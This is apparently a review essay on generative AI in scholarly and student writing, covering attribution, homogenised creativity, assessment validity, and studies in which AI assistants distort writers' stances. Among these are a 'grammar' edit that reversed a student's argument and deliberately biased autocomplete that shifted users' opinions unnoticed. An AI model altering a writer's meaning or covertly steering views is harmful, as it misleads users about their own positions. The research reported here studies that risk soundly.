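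This isn't plagiarism in the usual sense, because the scholar could not have cited a paper they had never heard of. The nearest older case is cryptomnesia, in which someone forgets having read an idea and later takes it for their own. Earp and colleagues identify two wrongs that cryptomnesia can cause: someone gets credit they have not earned, and the person who had the idea first loses credit they deserve. Disclosing the AI use deals with the unearned credit, since readers then know that the scholar did not come up with the paragraph alone, but Smith still gets no credit.

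Readers also lose something. Suppose García found a subtle error in Smith's paper in 1978 and Müller fixed it in 1981. Scholars who do not know the idea was Smith's have no reason to look for García's or Müller's work, so they may repeat the error or waste years fixing it again. This seems at least as good a reason to care about the case as the effect on Smith's career, and it would apply even if Smith were dead.

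How the idea reached the page affects who is at fault. If the scholar pasted Smith's article into the chat, failing to cite it is ordinary carelessness. If the model found the article with a search tool, someone could have traced the idea back to it. The case is harder when the idea comes from the model's training, which leaves no trail to its source.

In that case, it is unclear whether Smith influenced the paragraph at all. Earp and colleagues compare her article with the Bible, which appears so often in training data that a model can quote it word for word, and with a well-known 2005 paper by Jones in a niche field, which probably does shape what a model writes about that field. Smith's single obscure article has a much weaker connection to any given output, and the model might have produced the same paragraph without it. So the scholars who most need citations would usually have the weakest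 case that a model had drawn on their work.

However, influence may be the wrong thing to look for. Scholars who learn that somebody reached their conclusion first normally cite the earlier work, whether or not they got the idea from it. So however the paragraph came about, the scholar should make a reasonable search for earlier work and cite Smith if the search finds her. Earp and colleagues suggest checking AI-generated passages with a literature review, plagiarism software or AI search tools. How hard to look should depend on how important the passage is, since most of what models write is too generic to have a single source. Ignorance also becomes a worse excuse as searching gets easier. Failing to have a model spend a few minutes searching the literature is closer to negligence than to the bad luck of missing an obscure paper in 1990.

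An obvious objection is that human writers have always absorbed ideas they cannot trace. Earp and colleagues imagine a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot about her, and passes on her idea to a scholar in conversation. Smith loses her credit in this case too, even if the scholar thanks the colleague. They reply that AI makes this occasional accident a regular part of how scholars write. They also argue that some of the blame disappears, because the scholar can share it with a forgetful colleague but not with a model.

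The point about scale is a good one if such cases are common, but Earp and colleagues give no documented example and no estimate of how many there are. The point about blame is weaker. A colleague who honestly forgot a paper from decades ago has done little wrong, so there is little blame to share in the human case either. In the AI case, blame could also fall on the developer, who might be able to build a model that traces its sources better. Earp and colleagues raise that possibility but do not settle whether developers have a duty to do so.

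### Postplagiarism

Sarah Elaine Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, thinks that AI requires a more general rethink. Since 2021 she has used the word "postplagiarism" for a period in which people routinely write together with machines. Eaton (2026), in *Postplagiarism and the Remaking of Education, 2000 to 2050*, restates its six tenets:

- Writing by humans and AI together becomes normal.
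- AI enhances human creativity and does not threaten it.
- AI lowers language barriers.
- People can hand work over to AI but stay responsible for the result.
- Attribution still matters, as respect for those one learns from more than as a citation technique.
- Inherited definitions of plagiarism need rethinking.

Eaton's position is less permissive than its name suggests, because she keeps both responsibility and attribution. She wants to abandon the search for purely human text. She thinks it may well be futile, and that it harms innocent people when detectors wrongly judge their writing to be AI-generated. These false positives disproportionately affect neurodivergent students and those studying in a second language. She wants assessment to be used to record how students learn instead of to police what they hand in.

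Eaton argued in her earlier version that trying to determine where the human ends and the AI begins is pointless. Bali asks how attribution can remain important if that is so, and says that a blurred line can still exist. Her question raises the most serious difficulty for postplagiarism, because writers can credit their sources only if they know which ideas came from where. Eaton could answer that writers often know this even when no outsider can tell, but that would preserve attribution only for honest writers.

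Bali disagrees most strongly with the claim about language. She had heard of international students who relied on machine-translated captions and reported a teacher for an offensive remark that turned out to be a translation error. Eaton earlier wrote that language barriers "disappear", but in the 2026 version writes only that AI lowers them. Bali also doubts that using a tool always means giving up control. Eaton replies that control over the process may pass to a machine, but accountability for the result does not. Dalhousie recommends the framework to its teachers but warns that it may be too optimistic about technology.

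Kumar tested Eaton's six tenets on 581 students in five English-speaking countries. Some 93% accepted that writing with AI is becoming normal. But about 66% disagreed with the framework about the distinction between human and AI text, and 61% were concerned about AI's effect on creativity. The 93% is weaker support for Eaton than it looks, because students can agree that writing with AI is becoming normal and still wish it weren't.

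### Do AI-assisted texts become more alike?

Direct tests of the claim about creativity give different answers for single texts and for many texts taken together. In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers with access to one idea, and 8.1% higher for those with access to five, than for those who worked alone. The less creative writers gained most.

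To find out how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser used software that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Doshi and Hauser multiplied the scores by 100 and compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, a real but fairly small effect. These increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range between the least and most typical stories written without AI, though later writers often quote the percentages as the increases themselves.

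Two writers who get similar plots from the same model have not copied each other, so no plagiarism rule could deal with the similarity. Each may also have a better story than they would have written alone. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines six experiments from four studies and estimates that AI assistance lowers the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. That would be a large effect, but six experiments are very few and the plausible range is wide, from 0.40 to 1.33.

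One explanation is that everyone in Doshi and Hauser's experiment got ideas from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, reran it with ten invented personas, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Each persona supplied 30 plots, and writers who used these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone. But researchers set up the personas, and most people who want a story idea will just ask for one.

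What the AI contributes also matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people invent metaphors for things like a boring class or a disgusting meal. One group worked alone, another received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third invented their own metaphors and received suggestions only for explaining them. On a scale from 0 to 1, suggested metaphors raised similarity by 0.036, while help with the explanations raised it by a negligible 0.007. Without AI, non-native English speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but that difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

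However, when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the responses of people who had received help only with explaining were clearly more alike than those of people who had worked alone. They expressed their ideas in more similar ways, even though the ideas themselves stayed varied. That would bother a publisher looking for distinctive voices, but might not bother one looking for new plots.

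Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, also found that having a person supply the idea helps. They passed stories along a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. All-AI chains scored 5.1 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for all-human ones, but their diversity (one minus the average similarity) was 0.19, against 0.53. When a human wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories became more varied and kept their high ratings. Having humans revise the stories also added variety, but the ratings fell.

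These experiments all used models that are now old, so the effect might have disappeared since. The best evidence that it hasn't is *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, which reports two trials with GPT-5 Mini, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Participants could use the model however they liked. Across the two trials, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones on 19 of 28 embedding comparisons. Editing helped a lot, since the model's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more uniform writing, so the problem may not go away as people get used to the tools.

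GPT-5 Mini is well behind today's best models, and there seems to be no comparable trial of people writing with those. Tests of models on their own suggest that newer ones are still repetitive. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. Frontier models in particular converged on a generic narrative. Telling the models what to avoid did not meaningfully help, and neither did raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random. Dong and Yakura asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to imitate each of their participants, using details such as age, education and first language. The results had only about 75% of the variety found in the writing of people who worked without AI.

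Writing done with AI is less uniform when writers have a reason to be original. In the two GPT-5 Mini trials, half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality. Among participants with AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches clearly more varied. It probably did the same for the stories, although that difference was not statistically significant. AI users offered the originality bonus kept consulting the model but copied less of its text. Their work was still less varied than that of people writing without AI.

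## How AI changes what writers say

A writer who reads and approves an AI draft would normally claim its opinions as their own, even though the draft may say something slightly different from what they think. It may also match what they think only because the AI changed their mind while they were writing.

### What writers approve

A distortion is a systematic change that AI assistance makes to a text's meaning or to how readers see its writer. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how common distortions are and whether writers leave them in.

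In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to one of three models from mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o), which wrote a new paragraph. They asked participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their own opinion.

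Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so they were not simply avoiding work.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on 29 features without being told that AI was involved. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, so it covers only AI text that people could plausibly have sent. All 29 ratings shifted. The table shows some of the changes on scales from 0 to 100.

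| How the paragraph or its writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that writers who used AI were more privileged. AI assistance multiplied the odds of a higher rating for education by 5.3 and for income by 4.4.

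A difference between two paragraphs does not show which is more accurate, because the writers may have undersold their confidence in their own prose. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. So the writers who said the AI paragraph reflected them better were, on average, probably wrong about how it would come across.

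AI raised apparent confidence most for writers who had seemed unusually hesitant in their own writing. They gained 18.3 points, while those who had already seemed very confident gained 2.6. A reader trying to tell which of two people is unsure would learn less from the AI versions than from the originals.

Giving the model more input reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change was about 10 points when the model expanded bullet points or had only a number to work from. It was 6.0 points when the model had the full paragraph and was told to improve it, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. The three models caused almost equal distortion, so switching between them would not have helped.

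Writers welcomed some of these changes. When asked how okay they were with AI making their writing clearer, they gave an average answer of 81 out of 100. The average was 35 for making their political stance seem more extreme, even though they had just approved paragraphs that did this.

### Warnings and a partial repair

The second study tested whether writers would act differently if they were warned that AI could do this. In it, 669 new writers did the same task, and most had to click through a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Depending on the group, the warning described distortions that people dislike, such as seeming more extreme, distortions that they like, such as seeming clearer, or both. None of the warnings detectably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred the AI's version.

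Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text, but the result doesn't quite support that, because someone can believe that AI tends to exaggerate opinions without noticing that it has exaggerated their own. A warning that pointed to the exaggerated sentence would be a better test.

The third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested a fix to the model instead. It used only bullet points as input, because they had produced the most exaggeration. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the polarising effect from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

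A second method, reranking, worked much better. The researchers trained one model to predict the stance that readers would see in an AI paragraph, and another to predict the stance they would have seen in the writer's own paragraph, using only the bullet points. The writing model then produced several candidates. If *s* is the predicted stance of a candidate and *t* is that of the writer's own text, both from 0 to 100, the candidate's excess extremity is

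$$\delta = |s-50| - |t-50|$$

The system picked the candidate with the smallest penalty, *w*|δ|, where δ is the candidate's score minus the score the writer's own text would get. The weight *w* is 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme than the writer and 0.448 if it is not, because more writers objected to being made extreme than to being made moderate. If the writer's own text would score 70 and the candidates score 85, 74 and 62, the penalties are about 10.3, 2.8 and 3.6, so the system picks the second candidate.

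The formula ignores which side of 50 a paragraph falls on, so a candidate that reversed the writer's view from 70 to 30 would get a perfect score. A model that has the writer's bullet points is unlikely to do that often, but a commercial version would need to rule it out.

Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Reranking also removed about 27% of the AI's boost to confidence and to clarity, because readers tend to see extreme paragraphs as more confident and clear. Röttger and colleagues fear that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting tools. That seems right for a company that competes on user ratings, although writers still preferred the reranked paragraph nearly half the time, so less distorting tools could still sell.

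### What distorted text does to readers

The last two studies tested whether any of this affects how readers behave. In the fourth, 802 readers had 20p for each paragraph they read and decided how much to send to its author. They believed the money would triple on the way and the author could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. They sent 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. In the fifth, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones.

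The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. Among the most distorted paragraphs, the advantage was 2.49 points in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Among the least distorted, it was 0.58 points in trust and undetectable in persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that distortion is responsible, rather than AI assistance as such. But their measure of distortion includes gains in clarity and informativeness, and they selected paragraphs by their distortion scores instead of varying distortion at random. Since AI changed weak writing most, the highly distorted group probably contained many weak human paragraphs that any competent rewrite would have beaten. It is also not obviously bad for a clearer argument to persuade more people. The trust result is more worrying, because a person does not become more likely to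 return money when a model improves their prose.

### A grammar edit that reverses an argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested AI editing on essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their essays themselves after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to expanding the ideas.

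In a comparison of the drafts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, the students' revisions moved their essays slightly in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, replacing personal arguments with impersonal ones.

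In one of their examples, Claude Haiku was asked to revise a student's essay for grammar. The student was doubtful about self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku changed the ending as follows.

| Part of the argument | Student | After the "grammar" edit |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| The conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready", until it can introduce the cars efficiently |
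| The transition period | It would cause "lingering tension" | It would cause tension and last until production costs fall |

The student's sentences had no grammatical mistakes to correct. The student's comparison meant that the benefits are no greater than the drawbacks, which supports the essay's conclusion that America is not ready. The edited comparison means that the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion, but the edited essay still concludes that America is not ready.

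Removing "perhaps" turns a tentative conclusion into a flat statement. The added condition changes the point, since the student doubted whether the cars were worth having and the edited version implies that they are, once someone works out how to introduce them. The edit also adds a claim about production costs. A student who skimmed the result would recognize the words "America is not ready" and could easily approve it.

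Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only to fix grammar, but their own results suggest that this is too strong. Along with the grammar instruction, the models received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Without the comments, the average shift in one set of embeddings fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. The line about production costs may have been an attempt to act on a comment, though it seems unlikely that an expert would ask for the comparison to be reversed. Large changes were also to be expected because the instruction that the paper calls "minimal" told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

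Asking only for grammar corrections is therefore probably much safer than the paper's summary implies. It isn't completely safe, because deleting a "perhaps" can change a claim while barely changing the essay's embedding.

A writer could ask a second model to check that an AI edit has preserved the meaning. Kaliutau (2026) tested this in *Same Change, Different Meaning* by changing one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always". When only the qualifier changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly accepted 12 of 73 altered passages as faithful. When another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences, it accepted 60 of 77. In one case, it approved a passage even though its output described the change from "often" to "always" as minor.

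A short checklist of changes to look for, including changes in certainty, frequency and scope, cut the model's wrong approvals to 1 in 78. The other three models showed the same pattern, though one still approved 19 of 80 with the checklist. Kaliutau did not measure how often a model using the checklist would reject a faithful rewrite, and most of the rewrites he reviewed contained other possible shifts in meaning. Still, the checklist takes almost no effort to use. People proofreading their own work probably have a similar problem, because an altered qualifier is harder to spot when every sentence has changed than when the rest of the paragraph is familiar.

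### More extreme or more neutral?

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available, to use however they liked. In the second group, 28 people used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it generate much of the essay. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

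The experiment doesn't show that the model made people neutral. Access to the model was random, but participants who had it chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness has less to say and may be more likely to rely on a chatbot. In that case, the heavy users would have written more neutral essays even without the model. Comparing all 55 people who had the model with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect. If the heavy users were more neutral only because undecided people chose to use the model more, the light users should also be less neutral than the people who wrote without it.

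If the effect is real, it seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, who found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The results may differ because their models always received the writer's opinion, since even the least detailed input was a rating of agreement. A model that is given a side writes the case for it and leaves out the writer's hesitation. In the money experiment, participants could paste in just the question, and a chatbot given only a contested question will often set out both sides.

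The edited essays partly test this explanation, because the models were given a full draft that took a position. One student had listed several arguments against self-driving cars, granted that both sides had a point and come down in favour. GPT-5 mini cut the objections to a brief admission that the technology is imperfect and called further investment "the responsible course", which fits the explanation well. But the student who doubted that America was ready had also made their position clear, and Claude Haiku's edit weakened it. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the revisions generally drifted towards supporting self-driving cars. Evidently, a model can still shift a text towards its default position even when the draft makes the writer's stance clear.

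The stance explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the two papers also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues had people rate how extreme a writer seemed about a specific policy, while Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort essays on a broad question into for, against and neutral. Neither paper tests the explanation directly by giving a model the same question with and without the writer's opinion. The logs of the money experiment might help, because they record which heavy users told the model what they thought.

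The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because both can leave a writer with text that misstates their view. Depending on the prompt, a person who mildly favours a policy can end up with a paragraph that strongly favours it or an essay that takes no side.

### Assistants with an opinion

In all these cases, AI changes the text without changing the writer's opinion. Other experiments have given people a writing assistant that favours one side to test whether their opinions change too.

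In the first large study of how AI changes what writers say, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. For the rest, an assistant based on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society with some writers, and that it is bad with others.

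People writing with an assistant that favored one side were about twice as likely to argue that side in any given sentence as people writing alone. Some of this was laziness, since the effect was strongest among those who finished fastest. But people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences still showed about half the effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

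Afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. These shifts are small by the usual standards of psychology, but they came from a few minutes' use of a model that is now very old.

Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% thought so when the suggestions matched their own view, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. Only a fifth of the people who disagreed with the assistant believed that it had influenced their argument.

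The same laboratory has since repeated the experiment on more divisive subjects. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* names Sterling Williams-Ceci as the lead researcher. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the people with AI support called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

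The shift toward the assistant's position also appeared among people who accepted none of its suggestions. This is stronger evidence than it might seem, because Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less of its text. Those who accept none should therefore, if anything, start out further from its position than average.

Warnings did not help here either. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that participants' attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them, before or after writing, that the AI was biased. These warnings were more specific than those Röttger and colleagues used, because they were about the assistant the participants were using. People may be unable to discount an influence they never notice, even when they are clearly told about it.

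How long such changes last is less clear. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, and others read a fixed text written by AI. The conversations made people put more weight on personal interests such as success, relative to obligations to others. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost vanished. So an assistant can influence people even when nobody has told it to take a side, though here the effect was brief. Deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks after five-minute chats.

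### How a suggestion becomes the writer's idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how autocomplete changes people's views. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then played each writer's session back to them and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded.

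In their account, the suggestion first captures the writer's attention. People normally pause to work out what to say next, and the assistant showed them a finished sentence during those pauses. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. The writer then keeps the suggestion if they broadly agree with it, even if it isn't what they wanted to say. Finally, they make it personal by rewording it or adding an example from their own life.

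Writers who start from their own memories ask themselves what they think. One man recalled that his wife had lost friends over politics on social media, and another participant had made new friends there during the pandemic. A writer who starts from an AI suggestion asks instead whether they agree with it, and people agree with many things they would never have brought up. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

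Another writer accepted the assistant's suggestion that social media was, overall, good for society, then deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the positives outweighed the negatives. Without that word the claim is at least as sweeping, though Bhat and colleagues treat the edit as making it more cautious. The edit felt like a way of exercising control, but it left the assistant's claim intact.

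Nearly all the writers felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they could not choose which suggestions they saw. Bhat and colleagues compare this to the way newspapers influence which issues people think about, even when they don't change anyone's opinion. They also cite research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are more convinced by arguments they work out themselves. A writer who adds a personal example to a suggested claim is helping to persuade themselves of it.

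The recorded sessions fit this account. When writers saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about 4 times as high, and the odds that they discussed it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the assistant was continuing the writer's own text, and someone who had just mentioned loneliness would get more suggestions about it. The comparison between the two assistants avoids this problem because writers were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch.

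These findings all concern suggestions that appear mid-sentence, from a model that researchers had deliberately biased. A writer who opens a chatbot after finishing a draft has already thought through the piece without being interrupted by autocomplete suggestions.

### Editors and friends change minds too

One objection is that people have always got their opinions from one another, so outside influence alone can't stop an opinion from being one's own. If a friend argues that standardised tests are unfair and someone comes to agree, that opinion is now their own. Similarly, an editor who asks "do you really mean always?" may make a writer realise that they don't.

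If an AI suggestion gives a writer a sound argument they had missed, and it convinces them, they have learned something. This is a good objection to the idea that a view is suspect just because it came from AI. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that such learning explains all of their results, because the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence rather than gradually, and because so few people noticed that its suggestions favored one view. The first reason is weak, since a good argument can persuade someone immediately.

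A more important difference is that the writer is unaware of the influence. The dinner guest knows that a friend is trying to persuade them, and can be more skeptical if the friend owns a tutoring company. An editor normally marks changes or sends a query. An autocomplete suggestion appears within the writer's own sentence, often in the first person, and most people assume it is balanced. Marking AI suggestions would make the assistant more like the editor.

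Autocomplete makes suggestions while the writer is still deciding what to say, whereas an editor sees a draft after that decision. Friends and editors also disagree with each other, so their influence partly cancels out across a population, while millions of people may use a model with the same slant.

None of these differences is absolute. Advertisers also influence people who don't notice, and newspapers reach millions. These experiments did not include a human co-writer with the same bias as the assistant, so they cannot show that AI sways people more than such a person would. Rahman and colleagues note that an interactive assistant shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text, which suggests that the interaction adds to the effect of the arguments. A colleague typing into a shared document might have a similar effect.

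Someone who approves a text is answerable for it, but their approval is weak evidence that they hold the opinions in it. A better test is whether they would keep the text after seeing what the AI had changed or added, and could defend it in their own words. The student whose "perhaps" disappeared would presumably want it back, along with the original comparison. The participant who accepted the critical suggestions stood by each criticism when they watched the replay, so the criticisms are theirs. It is less clear that the essay's overall verdict is theirs, because they never weighed the benefits they had planned to write about.

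Naaman told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the idea started with him. This should keep AI suggestions from influencing him before he has made up his mind. It is less useful against exaggeration, since all the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study wrote a full paragraph of their own before approving the AI's.

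## What a student's text can show about learning

A student who gets an argument from a chatbot, checks it and learns to defend it may understand the subject well. A classmate might paste in the same argument without reading it. If their essays are equally good, a teacher who sees only the essays has no reason to mark them differently and cannot tell which student has learned anything.

### The inference behind a grade

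Validity is the degree to which an assessment result supports a conclusion about what a student knows or can do. It depends on the conclusion as well as the assessment. An essay on automation can be good evidence that a student understands some economics but poor evidence that they could explain it aloud.

A teacher grading an essay normally reasons like this:

1. The essay is good.
2. The student produced it.
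3. So the student has the knowledge and skill that a good essay requires.

A good essay shows that a student has learned the material only if people can rarely write one without that knowledge. There were always exceptions, such as students who memorised a model answer or whose parents did half the work. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a UK study of students' experiences, concludes that the gap between submitting work and understanding it predates AI, and that the design of assessments is widening it.

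Using AI usually doesn't affect the first claim, since a generated essay can be excellent. It weakens the second, and how much depends on how the student used AI.

| Way of writing | Did the student produce it? | What a good essay is still evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Yes | Understanding, argument and command of English |
| Corrected | Yes, apart from spelling and grammar | Understanding and argument |
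| Rewritten | Most of the content but not the wording | Having roughly these ideas, but not expressing or connecting them well |
| Expanded | Only the main points | Knowing which points matter, but not being able to explain them |
| Generated | No | Almost nothing about the subject |

The teacher usually doesn't know which row applies, so even an unaided essay becomes weaker evidence. Let *K* mean that a student understands the topic and *G* that their essay is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer of a good essay understands the topic is

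$$P(K\mid G)=\frac{P(G\mid K)\,P(K)}{P(G\mid K)\,P(K)+P(G\mid \text{not }K)\,P(\text{not }K)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the class understands the topic. Without AI, 80% of those who understand it write a good essay, and so do 20% of those who don't. A student who writes a good essay then has an 80% chance of understanding the topic. If AI raises the two rates to 90% and 70%, that chance drops to 56%, barely above the 50% the teacher could assume before reading the essay. A good essay becomes weaker evidence of understanding for every student, including those who wrote without AI. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise concludes that output is no longer reliable evidence of learning once nobody can distinguish it from human work.

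### When nobody has cheated

Suppose the teacher allows any use of AI, and a student generates an essay and says so. The student has broken no rule and misled nobody. The student may even have produced the essay, as an accountant produces accounts with a spreadsheet. But producing it no longer requires the knowledge, so the inference fails at its unstated assumption rather than its second step.

Dawson and colleagues argue that validity matters more than cheating. Ansari (2026) takes up their argument in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, and quotes their view that the challenge is "not one of student morality but one of assessment design". If a university punished every cheat but permitted AI in every essay, its students would be honest, but their marks would not show what they had learned.

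Ansari describes a compulsory undergraduate course that used a take-home exam, with AI allowed, until 2024. Between 2.1% and 5.7% of students failed each year. In 2025 the course switched to a supervised exam with the same content, examiner and grading, and 18.4% failed. The low failure rates go back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Having notes and plenty of time at home probably explains much of it. Other things changed along with the format, so the study shows only an association.

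One reply is that universities should test what students can do with AI, since graduates will have it at work. That is sensible, but Ansari treats ability with AI as a separate claim about the student. An essay written with any available tool is evidence of the quality of work the student can produce with those tools, whereas a supervised exam is evidence of what they can do unaided. If people who never took the course could produce equally good essays with the same model, a high mark is weak evidence of what the course taught. Graduates who have to catch a model's mistakes will also need some knowledge of their own.

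### What marks AI work gets

In the best-known blind test, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted entirely AI-written answers for 33 invented students to unsupervised exams in five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the submissions, and the AI answers scored on average half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The model was GPT-4, which is now very old, so these figures are best treated as minimums for newer models.

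*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) describes a similar test on all eight written exams in a first-year mathematics programme at a leading UK university. The researchers generated several AI answers to each of 33 questions, transcribed them and had markers grade them blind alongside the students' scripts. They then combined the answers into many simulated exam entries. Overall, the AI's marks were at first-class degree level. The students had sat these exams in a supervised room without notes, so the result is a good indication of what the university would lose by letting them take the same papers home.

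In physics, the marks AI-written work receives depend on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), from Durham University, reports no significant difference between the marks human examiners gave to AI-written essays and to students' essays. But AI-written code averaged 40.7 out of 70, compared with 64.3 for students' code. The coding result offers departments little reassurance, because models have become much better at programming and a student who got a poor answer could ask for another.

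AI agents, which are programs that let a model use tools over many steps, extend the problem from single essays to whole assignments. An agent can search for sources, then write a plan, several drafts and a reflection on how the drafts improved. Teachers who used to ask for these stages as a sign of effort can no longer assume that a person did them.

### What England's regulator found

The Office for Students and Advance HE, a charity that works on university teaching, studied the problem between June and September 2026. They held roundtables and interviews and ran an online survey (Office for Students, *Artificial intelligence in higher education*, 2026). More than 300 people from at least 127 institutions took part, including 91 students or student representatives (McVitty, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, 2026).

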